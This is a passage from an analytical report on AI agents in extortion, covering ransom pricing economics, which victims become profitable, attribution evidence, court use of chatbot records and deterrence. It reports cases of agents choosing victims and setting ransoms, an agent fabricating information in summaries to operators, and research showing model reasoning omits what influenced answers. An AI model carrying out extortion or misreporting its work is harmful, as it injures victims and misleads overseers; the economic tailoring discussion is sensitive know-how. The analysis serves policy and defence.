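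## Whether an agent that picks victims and prices makes extortion pay more

An operator who lets an agent choose the victims and set the price may hope to get more money from each victim, or to reach more victims with the same effort. The research gives more support to the hope of reaching more victims. Extortionists already study the finances of large companies, so an agent adds less there. It could make more difference with small victims, who until now have seldom been worth the effort of a tailored threat.

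### One price for everyone or a price for each

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) bases its account of criminals' profits on each victim's willingness to pay, which is the most that victim would pay rather than suffer the threatened harm. A victim pays if the demand is no higher than this amount, and otherwise the criminal gets nothing. The amount depends on how much the victim values the files and how far she trusts the criminal to return them. Someone who values her files at $1,000 but doesn't expect to get them back may be willing to pay nothing.

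If a criminal asks every victim for the same price, p, the expected income per victim is:

p × the share of victims who would pay p

Suppose the most each victim would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. If the criminal demands $20,000, 80 per cent of victims pay, and he averages $16,000 per victim. He averages the same if he demands $80,000, because only 20 per cent pay. A demand of p dollars brings in an average of p × (1 − p/100,000), which is highest when p is $50,000. Half the victims then pay, and he averages $25,000 per victim.

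A criminal who charges that single price still loses money in two ways. A victim who would have paid $90,000 keeps $40,000 of it, and one who would have paid $30,000 pays nothing. Price discrimination, charging each victim according to what that victim would pay, recovers both losses. A criminal who knew every victim's limit and asked for just under it would collect from everyone and average almost $50,000 per victim, twice what the best single price yields.

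Partial knowledge brings in part of the difference:

| What the criminal can tell about a victim | Best prices | Share who pay | Income per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Whether the limit is above or below $50,000 | $25,000 or $50,000 | 75% | $31,250 |
| Which quarter of the range the limit is in | $12,500, $25,000, $50,000 or $75,000 | 87.5% | about $39,000 |
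| The exact limit | Just under the limit | 100% | almost $50,000 |

The last row is an upper limit that no real criminal reaches, because victims hide what they can pay and may not know it themselves. In 2017 Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought that individually tailored ransoms were a long way off. The operators of one ransomware family were already spying on victims' finances to set their demands, but this took too much time to do at scale. An agent that reads financial records, as the one in GTG-2002 did, removes much of that work.

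The gain from tailoring is larger when a few victims would pay far more than the rest. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at a university event how much compensation they would want for losing all their computer files. The average was £547. By these answers, the best single ransom would be around £950, which only about 10 per cent would pay, bringing in an average of £99 per victim. More than 40 per cent would pay a ransom of £150, but that would bring in only about £60 per victim. Charging each victim the amount they named would bring in the full £547 average, more than five times as much as the best single price. But the loss was imaginary, and when the question was how much people would pay to get their files back, the average fell to £276.

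### How much tailoring people already do

An agent adds only the difference between its prices and those a person would have set. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, analysed 382 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022 that victims had reported to the Dutch police or an incident-response company. Among those who paid, insured victims paid 2.7 times as much as uninsured ones, after allowing for differences such as revenue. Victims whose data the criminals had copied paid 4.4 times as much as those whose data they had only locked. Some of these differences may reflect how much the victims had to lose, but criminals do look for insurance policies in stolen files and check companies' revenue in commercial databases.

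About 28 per cent of victims paid. The average payment was roughly €431,000 but the median was €35,000, so a small number of large payments supplied most of the money. A criminal has the strongest reason to do his research by hand in those cases.

*We wait, because we know you* (Hack and Wu, 2021), a study for the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, covers more than 700 negotiations from 2019 and 2020. The attackers had often studied the victim's finances before locking its computers, and in most cases they had a good idea of what it would pay, if it paid at all. An agent may save the criminal some research on such victims, but it has little room to improve the price.

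### Which victims become worth attacking

An attack is worthwhile for a criminal who cares only about money if:

chance of payment × payment > cost of the attack

If one victim in four pays, a gang that puts $20,000 worth of work into each attack needs payments of more than $80,000 to make a profit. That rules out most small businesses. If an agent reduces the cost to $500, a payment of just over $2,000 is enough. No victim pays more than before, but many more are worth attacking. The bookkeeper had a week to get through a dozen restaurants' files, so she would probably have ignored a café hiding a few hundred pounds. If an agent could read the files and draft the letters, she might target the café too.

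Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why cheap labour of this kind could change whom criminals attack. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and learning to use it. Criminals pay that cost once, however many victims they reach, so they have reason to target software with millions of users. Tailoring the threat adds a cost for each victim, so criminals who attack widely usually make the same threat to everyone. Until recently, they had to choose between a tailored attack on one rich target and a generic attack on many poor ones, but language models could let them tailor attacks to many victims.

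The researchers tested the idea on half a million public emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They gave a model the emails of each of 150 employees and asked it to describe the people that employee was writing to. Without further help, it identified one trader's affair with a colleague. Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If the affair was the only secret worth paying to hide, the search would have made a profit only if the trader paid more than that.

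Carlini and colleagues accepted that some of their attacks were too expensive to use widely at 2025 prices. Finding three serious flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions cost $270, which they thought was probably more than the flaws were worth to a criminal. But they expected prices to keep falling. One small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the Enron emails, for less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would cut the cost of the search for the affair from thousands of dollars to tens.

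By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting this change in real attacks. It concluded that autonomous AI lowers an attacker's costs while leaving the potential payoffs "largely unchanged", which makes marginal targets viable and encourages more attacks. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another, one actor targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Shao (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, also concluded that going after less obvious targets now takes little time or effort. The article relies on Anthropic's findings, so it is not independent evidence.

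Breaking in is only part of the work of extortion. Somebody still has to work out what the data is worth, write to the victim and answer the replies. Anthropic found that people were heavily involved in making money from what the agents stole. A gang that can break into 200 companies in a weekend but negotiate with only ten can't fully exploit the other 190.

According to *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), this bottleneck already shapes the market. Attackers ask for a low fixed sum when the likely payment would not cover the cost of negotiating, and they keep high opening demands and haggling for richer victims. An agent that could negotiate cheaply would make haggling profitable with less wealthy victims, and a dental practice might then receive the kind of carefully researched demand that only large companies get today.

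### Threats, promises and the negotiator who cannot concede

Knowing what a victim would pay is of little use unless the victim believes the threat. In the 1970s the economist Reinhard Selten modelled this problem as a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts his model to ransomware.

The criminal demands a ransom, D, and the victim offers an amount, C. If C is lower than D, the criminal may get angry and destroy the files, even though he gains nothing by it. In the model, the chance of this is a × (1 − C/D), so it grows with the gap between the demand and the offer. Here a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how hot-headed the victim believes the criminal to be. If the criminal keeps his temper, he accepts the offer, since any money is better than none.

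If a is zero, the victim can offer a few dollars and be sure that he will accept, so his demand means nothing. Otherwise, if he runs no risk of arrest, the highest ransom she will pay in full is:

D = W × a / (1 + a)

where W is her willingness to pay. Suppose W is $90,000 and a is 0.5, which gives a ransom of $30,000. If she offered $20,000 instead, she would have a one-in-six chance of losing files worth $90,000 to her. Her expected cost would be about $31,700, so she does better to pay the full demand. If he had asked for $60,000, she would have done better to make a low offer and take the risk.

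Under this formula, the most hot-headed criminal gets no more than half of W when there is no risk of arrest. Cartwright and colleagues write that a criminal who refuses all counter-offers could get close to the whole amount, but that result requires a different model, in which the victim can only accept or refuse.

The victim also has to believe the criminal's promise to return the files. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they will be lost even after payment, the $30,000 ransom falls to $27,000. If the victim is sure that they will be lost, it falls to zero. A criminal who can take the money without returning the files is therefore worse off for having that option, as long as his victims know about it.

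The economist Thomas Schelling is known for a more general version of this point, that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. Suppose a man selling a house leaves for a month at sea, having authorised his solicitor to accept no less than £300,000. A buyer who hoped to get the house for £280,000 but would pay £300,000 has nobody to negotiate with.

An operator could try the same thing by giving an agent a minimum price and then making himself unreachable. The delegation itself would then earn him money, however clever the agent was, but only if the victim believed the limit was real. She sees only a message that the price is final, which any haggler might write. She can't inspect the agent's instructions or know that the operator won't come back and change them. And if the minimum is more than she can pay, he loses the smaller sum he would have accepted.

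An operator would also struggle to combine this advantage with price discrimination. To fit the price to each victim, the agent must be free to revise its demand as it learns more. Victims who realise this have a reason to hold out for a lower price.

An agent may also extract more money because it can wait without getting tired or neglecting other victims. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues apply a standard model in which the two sides take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. If both value a dollar next week at 90 cents today, a criminal who makes the first offer and has no costs gets about 53 per cent of the most the victim would pay. If the criminal values next week's dollar at 99 cents and the victim still values it at 90, the criminal's share rises to about 92 per cent.

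Most criminals who attack many companies can already wait, though, and delay may reduce the sum they are bargaining over. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, point out that a company with locked computers loses money every day. As the talks go on, more of the damage has already happened, so it is worth paying less to prevent the rest. Time matters less when the threat is only to publish data, because the company can keep working. Hack and Wu say that such negotiations can last much longer, which would suit an agent.

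### Why large demands with large discounts seem to work

In 2017 Hernandez-Castro and colleagues concluded that extortionists should not haggle. If one victim gets a discount, later victims will expect the same, so a criminal with a steady supply of victims does better by building a reputation for never lowering his price. The researchers predicted that ransomware groups would eventually adopt fixed prices.

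Hack and Wu found otherwise in the negotiations they studied from 2019 and 2020. Victims obtained discounts of between 10 and 90 per cent, and in two thirds of cases the discount was more than half. These negotiations took place after the victim had decided to pay, so they provide little evidence of how many victims a discount persuades to pay.

Meurs and colleagues also looked at refusals. They compiled records of 481 attacks from the Dutch police and an incident response firm, and studied transcripts of 237 negotiations with 23 ransomware groups. Victims who faced a high opening demand followed by a large discount paid more often than victims who faced a low, fixed price. An operator might conclude that his agent should open high and then offer a large discount.

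The researchers' explanation is that gangs offer discounts only to victims who negotiate. In a hypothetical case, a gang asks 100 small firms for a fixed $2,000, and ten pay. It also asks 100 large companies for $1 million each. Sixty of them restore their files from backups or never reply. The other 40 start talking, the gang offers them all half price, and 20 pay. The discounted demand appears to succeed half the time and the $2,000 demand only a tenth of the time. But the 40 companies had already shown, by replying, that they might need a deal. If the gang had asked the small firms for $1 million and then offered them half price, they would all have refused.

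The more detailed results support this explanation. In the transcripts, victims who faced higher opening demands were less likely to pay once the researchers controlled for the number of messages exchanged, and the size of the discount made no significant difference. In the incident records, victims who could fully restore their files from backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay.

None of the 43 negotiations with ten messages or fewer ended in payment, compared with 45 per cent of those with more than 100. Here too, the difference does not show that a tireless agent could earn more by keeping victims talking, because a company that intends to pay has more to discuss, such as the price, the deadline and proof that the files can be recovered. In the incident records, negotiations that went on for more days were less likely to end in payment.

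Holding firm on price does not look profitable either. LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of about 8 per cent, and only 7 per cent of its victims in the transcripts paid. Three more flexible groups, Akira, Conti and REvil, gave average discounts of 22 to 41 per cent, and about a third of their victims paid. Meurs and colleagues suggest that LockBit's strategy was poor, although the groups may also have attacked different kinds of company. Their study is observational, so it can't establish what would have happened to the same victim under a different strategy.

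### What the payment figures can show

None of these studies measures how much an agent adds to ransom income. Hack and Wu's negotiations and the Dutch incidents took place before the first documented case of an agent working out ransom amounts. The transcripts run to July 2025, but the analysis doesn't separate human negotiators from automated ones. Carlini and colleagues tested what models could find and what the search would cost, but not whether anyone would pay. Anthropic judged that payoffs are largely unchanged, but it seldom sees what victims pay.

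General figures on ransom payments don't show whether agents make extortion pay more. Meurs and colleagues cite data from the negotiation firm Coveware showing that the average payment rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Nearly all of that increase came before agents are known to have set any ransoms. Meurs and colleagues link it to the shift from automatic fixed demands to selected victims and negotiated prices, which people did without agents.

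The figures also vary with the choice of victims. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Sophos in which the median payment in 2024 was $2 million, more than fifty times the median in the Dutch data. If an agent increased ransoms by a fifth, the effect would be too small to detect among differences of that size.

If agents mainly bring in smaller victims, the average payment could fall while criminals earn more. For example, if agents add a thousand payments of $5,000 to ten payments of $1 million, the total rises from $10 million to $15 million, but the average drops from $1 million to about $15,000. A lower average payment for 2026 would therefore not show that agents had failed to make extortion more profitable. Researchers would need to know how many victims of each size had paid, and ideally whether a person or an agent had set the demand.

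For now, the case that agents make extortion pay more rests mainly on lower costs. This argument is fairly strong, because cheaper attacks make more victims profitable even if ransoms don't rise. The idea that agents also set more profitable ransoms is sound in theory but has little evidence behind it, and an agent that sets them badly could earn less than a criminal who charges everyone the same.

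### Mistakes and broken promises

Carlini and colleagues argue that errors matter little to criminals. If a model wrongly reports a weakness in 10 per cent of its attempts, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of his income. This is reasonable for break-ins, but errors in pricing can cost him more.

In the earlier example, victims' limits run evenly from $0 to $100,000. Suppose the agent's estimates of those limits are always wrong by 20 per cent, half of them too high and half too low. If it demands exactly what it estimates, half the victims refuse because the price is above their limit, and the other half pay 80 per cent of their limit. The average income is $20,000 per victim, less than the $25,000 from asking everyone for $50,000. An operator who knew about the errors could tell the agent to demand less, but he may not find out until victims refuse.

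Broken promises could do more lasting damage to extortion profits. Victims pay because extortionists mostly keep their word. In Hack and Wu's cases, the groups always kept the agreement, although half of the decryption tools they supplied worked inefficiently. Meurs and colleagues found that of 119 victims who paid, three never received a key and eight received one that was late or only partly worked. At least nine faced a further demand after paying.

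An agent like the one in JadePuffer, which never stored its encryption key, would break the promise to restore files every time. Cartwright and colleagues observe that a victim who complains online is likely to write only that the files are gone, not whether the criminal was punishing a low offer or made a mistake. Other victims may then trust all extortionists less, not just the agent's operator. Many careless agents could therefore reduce what competent criminals can charge.

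More attacks might also make victims less willing to pay. In 2021 Hack and Wu expected society to grow tired of ransomware as it spread, and companies to pay less often. They thought criminals might respond with more aggression, or with ransoms low enough to make paying attractive. Agents would make low ransoms more practical, because a cheaper attack can profit from a smaller payment.

### Victims with agents of their own

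Victims can use software to bargain too. Zhang and colleagues designed an automated negotiation in which the two sides' computers jointly calculate whether a deal is possible, and at what ransom, without revealing either side's limit. If there is no deal, the criminal learns nothing about what the victim would have paid, which is the information that price discrimination depends on. A quick settlement also spares the victim days of lost business.

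But the criminal has to agree to use it, and he has little reason to if his agent has already read the victim's accounts and insurance policy. Quick, painless settlements might also lead more victims to pay, which would help the next extortionist. An agent that simply bargained for the victim would not need the criminal's consent. It could bargain as patiently as the criminal's agent, and it would give a small firm some of the expertise that large companies buy from professional negotiators.

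A working backup is still the surest protection against losing files. In the earlier Dutch data, Meurs and colleagues found that 11 per cent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27 per cent of those with none. Backups don't help against a threat to publish the files, which may give criminals a reason to rely more on that threat.

Under a single price, backups also protect people who don't have them. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues explain that each person who backs up their files, or refuses to pay, reduces demand and so lowers the most profitable ransom to ask of everyone else. Tailored prices would weaken that protection. If an agent set a dentist's ransom from the dentist's own records, the backups of the accountant next door would no longer lower it, though they would still make extortion less profitable overall and so might discourage some attacks.

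## What evidence can show who made a decision

Suppose the dentist receives a demand for £4,200 and reports it. The police have to find the operator behind the attack. A court that tries him may also have to decide whether he or his agent chose the dentist and the sum, and what he knew when the demand went out. Evidence that settles one of these points may not help with the others. For example, a payment into the operator's bank account can identify him without showing whether he or the agent chose the sum.

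### Tracing the person

An operator who pays for access to a model usually gives the provider an email address and a payment card, and the provider records the internet addresses he connects from. These details tie an account to the crime, but the account's owner may be another victim. CyberScoop reports that JadePuffer's agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini while searching its victim's systems. If a criminal used stolen keys like these to run his next attack, the providers' logs would point to the company he had robbed.

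A provider can also see everything an account does without knowing who is using it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said only that GTG-2002 appeared to be the work of an individual outside the United States, according to Gizmodo. The security firm Gambit recovered more than a thousand of an attacker's prompts after a breach of Mexican government bodies, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that the firm had not linked the attack to a specific group.

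Investigators can trace prompts to a person if they have another way of connecting that person to the prompts. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, discusses the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The administrator of several child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent how he used ChatGPT, and had shared prompts and responses. The government cited two distinctive prompts and their responses in its warrant application and asked for details about whoever had entered them. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data, and the government has arrested a suspect.

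The same method might work for extortion, because the victim already has text that the agent wrote. Police could ask the provider which account generated the ransom note. A long, distinctive note is unlikely to match more than one account, but Pfefferkorn warns that broader "reverse prompt warrants" could cover people nobody has reason to suspect. She also asks how well OpenAI can search its users' conversations for a particular passage, and how far back.

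A seized device is often better evidence than an account. The Department of Justice (2026) describes the conviction of Curry, a Charlotte man who threatened to publish a company's data unless it paid him in cryptocurrency. FBI agents searched his home and seized devices that showed he was the extortionist who called himself "Loot". A laptop used to launch an agent would carry similar traces, although in a shared house the prosecution might still have to prove who launched the agent.

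Cryptocurrency payments also leave a trail. Anyone can follow bitcoin from one address to the next on its public ledger, but the ledger doesn't include names. Those usually come from an exchange that checked a customer's identity before turning the coins into cash. The trail can prove who collected a ransom but is little evidence of who set it. It can also end with a hired money launderer, or with a stranger if the model copied the address from its training data, as may have happened in JadePuffer.

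Undercover work can produce evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's logs. In November 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, whose company claimed to recover files for ransomware victims without paying the attackers. *To Catch a Ransomware Scammer, FBI Posed as Both Victim and Attacker* (Thalen, 2026) describes how the FBI had tested this claim in June by playing both the victim and the gang. According to the indictment, Palacio haggled with the supposed gang, paid it about $6,000 for the decryption key and charged the supposed victim $13,260. *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks* (Department of Justice, 2026) adds that the company had told the undercover victim that it never negotiated with attackers or paid them. Because the FBI played both roles, it could check these statements against Palacio's dealings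 with the gang.

Prosecutors do not allege that Palacio used AI. If an extortionist did use it, an officer posing as a victim could prolong the negotiation and pay a ransom that investigators would then trace. But if an agent handled the whole conversation, the officer might learn nothing about its operator until that person moved the money.

### The clues that delegation removes

Criminals who negotiate a ransom themselves can leave clues to their identity, such as a repeated misspelling, a regional phrase or a habit of going quiet at the same hour every night. An agent can hide these clues because it can write fluently in a language its operator does not speak and reply at any hour. Investigators who study the ransom messages may learn which model wrote them, but thousands of other people use the same model. They could therefore attribute the messages of two unrelated extortionists to the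 same person, or fail to connect messages from one operator who switches models.

Some of the operator's habits still show in the evidence because he makes some arrangements himself. Clark linked JadePuffer's two attacks through an email address in the ransom notes. The operator also has to sleep, so the times when he logs in and approves the agent's actions may reveal his working hours, even if the agent never stops. The provider can see those times, but the victim usually can't.

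Technical habits are also losing some of their value as evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to match with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Investigators can no longer safely assume that a wide range of techniques indicates a professional team.

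Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. An actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 received the maximum score, although its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

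The study measures how dangerous the actors were and doesn't test whether anyone could identify them. It covers only people Anthropic caught and has no comparable group from before AI, so it cannot show that skilled and unskilled attackers used to differ more. It does show that ATT&CK, which investigators use in the records they share, has no category for an agent that selects its own targets, so an analyst who finds one has no standard way to report it.

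Delegating to an AI agent also removes the human partners who might keep an operator's messages or testify against him. Prosecutors would then lack the kind of evidence they have in the Department of Justice's case against Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, two brothers who allegedly destroyed US government databases after losing their jobs with a contractor. The indictment cites the brothers' discussion of cleaning out their house before a police search.

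An operator can also avoid using a provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on his own computer or a rented server. Then no provider can monitor his prompts, ban him or notice that the same customer is attacking ten firms. He still has to reach his victims over a network and collect the money. If he rents a server, the hosting company will have records. Otherwise the best record of who decided what may be on his own computer, which he can encrypt or wipe.

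### Separating the agent's choices from the operator's

If the police do obtain the records of the attack on the dentist, they might find a log like this one:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 21:04 | Operator instructs the agent to find small practices and charge what they will bear |
| Tuesday 03:12 | Agent ranks 40 practices and puts the dentist's first |
| Tuesday 03:15 | Agent recommends a demand of £4,200 |
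| Tuesday 08:40 | Operator opens the agent's summary |
| Tuesday 08:41 | Operator approves the demand |
| Tuesday 08:42 | Agent sends it |

This is strong evidence that the operator wanted an extortion and that the agent picked the dentist and the amount to demand. The operator gave no further instruction between nine in the evening and the recommendation. He adopted both choices when he approved it. One minute was enough time to read a name and an amount, but not to check how the agent had compared 40 practices.

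Even a complete log can mislead, because it records only what passed through the agent. The operator may have had a grudge against this dentist and chosen search criteria that he knew would put her first. He may also have settled on a figure with a friend in person. In both cases the agent would appear to have made a decision that a person had already made.

The number of prompts does not show who made the decisions. In the Mexican breach, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands by the AI, or about five per prompt, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1*. The attacker was clearly involved throughout, but a single prompt can leave the choice of victim to the AI, while a hundred others only correct errors in the code.

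A file of standing instructions, like the one in GTG-2002, can reveal more about the operator's aim than the prompts because it sets out what he wanted in every session. It may also reveal more than a human gang's conversations would. Gang members who have known each other for years can plan a crime in hints and half-sentences, and a defence lawyer can suggest an innocent meaning for each. An operator who wants an agent to find victims and collect money usually has to spell out much of the plan.

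An operator can lie in an agent's instruction file, as the GTG-2002 operator did, or may have copied the file from another criminal without reading it closely. Some agents also add notes to their own instruction files, so an investigator has to establish who wrote each line before treating it as the operator's plan.

When there are no logs, investigators have to work from what the agent left on the victim's systems. A repair as fast as the one in JadePuffer makes it unlikely that a person was typing at that moment, but it cannot show who planned the attack. In that case, a person had chosen the victim. A slow attack does not prove that a person was in control either, since an operator can tell an agent to wait.

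Comments in the code are easier to fake than speed, because a person could add chatty explanations to blame a machine. Comments can also be wrong, like the JadePuffer comment about a backup that Clark never found.

### Whether the agent's reasoning explains its choice

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the dentist's case came to trial, the prosecution might show the jury a passage in which the agent noted that she had recently remortgaged her house, had cash available and would pay to protect her patients. The passage would seem to be the agent's own account of how it chose her.

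Research gives jurors reason to be careful with such a passage. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the model relied on the hint but gave different reasons. The explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a longer explanation was not a sign of honesty.

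The percentages shouldn't be applied to an extortion, because newer models have replaced both of the ones tested and choosing a victim is more complicated than answering a test question. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation may leave out what actually influenced the model's answer. The agent might have ranked the dentist first because her name was at the top of a list.

The written reasoning is more reliable as a record of what information the agent had. If it quotes the dentist's mortgage, the agent had read about the mortgage, whether or not it affected the demand. Investigators could test the explanation by running the model again with the mortgage removed from the files. If the demand stayed at £4,200 in repeated runs, the mortgage probably did not matter. They would need the same version of the model and the same instructions, and the provider may have withdrawn that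 version by the time of the trial. Providers may also disclose only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out further details.

Evidence of who made a decision makes little difference if the operator ordered an extortion, since he is guilty however the agent made its choices. It matters more if he claims he wanted something lawful. If the agent described threats as its own idea in its reasoning, that would support his claim, but it would not prove what he intended.

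### Proving what the operator knew

An agent may have given its operator false information. In the GTG-1002 campaign, according to MITRE, the people who approved the data theft worked from a summary that the agent had written. Their approval is good evidence that they intended to take the data. But their knowledge of its contents depended on the summary, which may have been wrong because Claude, the agent, fabricated information during the campaign.

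A record that the operator opened a report doesn't prove that he read it. His next actions can be better evidence of what he knew. If he replied with a question about one paragraph, he had read at least that paragraph. If he turned off the reports just after the agent mentioned threatening someone, a prosecutor could argue that he was wilfully blind.

Timing was important in the Akhter case too. About one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb Akhter allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. If the allegation is true, he can hardly have thought the deletion was routine. The brothers also asked the tool for commands they did not know, according to the Department of Justice's indictment, which suggests they had already decided what to destroy and lacked only the knowledge of how to do it.

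A question asked after the crime is weaker evidence than one asked before it. An operator who asks a chatbot the next day whether extortion carries a prison sentence may be guilty, or may have just discovered what his agent did overnight.

### How chat records reach a criminal court

Police can get chat records from the suspect's devices or from the provider, which may also come forward unasked. TechSpot reports that in a Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI after a ChatGPT user repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend.

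The rules for compelling a provider to hand over users' chats are unsettled in the United States. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, may protect chatbot users, but the law firm Perkins Coie calls this an open question. Speakers on a 2026 panel that the firm describes argued that police should generally need a warrant. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on access to customers' messages. The citations suggest that the government thinks the Act covers prompts and responses, though the affidavit is vague about this.

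Suspects have had mixed success in keeping their chats with AI systems private. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge held that prosecutors could read about 31 documents that the FBI had found in the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors. Heppner had used Claude to prepare his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation, and had later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. He suggested that the outcome might have been different if they had.

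In June 2026 a New York state judge reached the opposite result in a civil case and blocked a demand for a user's ChatGPT records, treating them as protected legal research, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Neither decision would protect an operator's instructions to his agent to carry out a crime, because those instructions are not preparation for a lawsuit.

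Even when investigators obtain the records, a jury may not find them persuasive. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a brush fire that later grew into the deadly Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Investigators obtained more than 40 warrants and reviewed over 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. The lead agent said Rinderknecht used ChatGPT as a diary. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* that the judge let the jury consider the chats as evidence of motive, state of mind or intent, but not as evidence that Rinderknecht had started the fire.

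Rinderknecht's lawyer pointed out that he had never asked ChatGPT for advice on plotting a fire. The Miami Herald reports that prosecutors said this argument entitled them to bring up earlier conduct that the judge had excluded as prejudicial. The jury split 10–2 in his favour, which ended the trial without a verdict. TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* reports that one juror said the logs proved nothing and that she talked to the chatbot all the time.

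A second jury convicted Rinderknecht of two arson offences in November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* that prosecutors said he had lied about where he was, and that his phone's location put him within feet of the growing fire. Because prosecutors had this other evidence, the conviction does little to show that chat records persuade juries.

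An operator's prompts should usually be stronger evidence than Rinderknecht's. Rinderknecht told a chatbot that he was angry, and the jury had to decide whether he had also lit a fire. An operator who instructs an agent to demand money has taken a step in the crime itself. If the prosecution can prove that the operator wrote the instruction and that the agent acted on it, jurors have much less to infer.

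Prosecutors can also lose this evidence if investigators seek it too late. In the Palisades investigation, agents began work ten days into January 2025 and could not obtain one phone company's data for New Year's Eve because the company kept it for only a limited time. A provider that deletes conversations quickly protects its lawful users' privacy, but it may also delete the only independent record of an operator's instructions.

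### When the operator works for a state

When a state-backed group delegates decisions to an agent, a government may be responsible for the result under international law even if no court convicts anyone. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of private people counts as a state's own if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' abuses merely because it had paid, trained and equipped them and helped select their targets. It would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A government that ordered a private group to steal from named companies would have given instructions, whether a person or an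 agent carried out the theft. If it only funded the group, and the group's agent chose the companies, the link would be much weaker. The articles refer to a "person or group of persons", so lawyers would first have to treat the agent's choice as the group's. If the operators belonged to an intelligence service, lawyers would not need to prove instructions, direction or control, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their orders. A provider's logs may show that an operator approved an attack, but they are unlikely to show which official, if any, ordered it.

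## Whether delegation weakens restraint and deterrence

Logs and payment trails can help to convict an operator, but they deter him only if he thinks about them before he starts. The theory of deterrence that Nerantzi and Sartor would apply to AI agents assumes that people weigh such risks. In Becker's original 1968 version, a person commits a crime when he expects to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Becker's theory holds that criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but face different costs and benefits.

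Becker's formula for what a person can expect from an offence is:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and Y is the income from the crime, including "psychic" income, so guilt or disgust reduces it. U converts money into satisfaction and can reflect whether a person enjoys or dislikes risk. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula simplifies to Y − p × f, the income minus the average cost of punishment.

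Delegation can change every term. Suppose a man is deciding whether to extort a firm, either with two accomplices or with an AI agent. The amounts below are invented, and the cost of the work includes the honest earnings he would give up.

| | Two accomplices | An agent | An agent on a closely monitored service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ransom | $30,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Work and accomplices' shares | $18,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
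| Moral discomfort | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of punishment | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| Cost of the punishment to him | $250,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average cost of punishment | $10,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| What he can expect | −$4,000 | +$17,000 | −$1,000 |

The agent brings in slightly less for the offender because it makes mistakes. It also leaves nobody to testify against him, and he avoids the longer sentence that American guidelines recommend for leaders. Most of the change comes from no longer having to pay accomplices.

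Deterring him from using the agent would require raising the average cost of punishment from $6,000 to more than $23,000. Courts could nearly quadruple the punishment, or the police could raise the chance of it from 3 per cent to just over 11.5 per cent.

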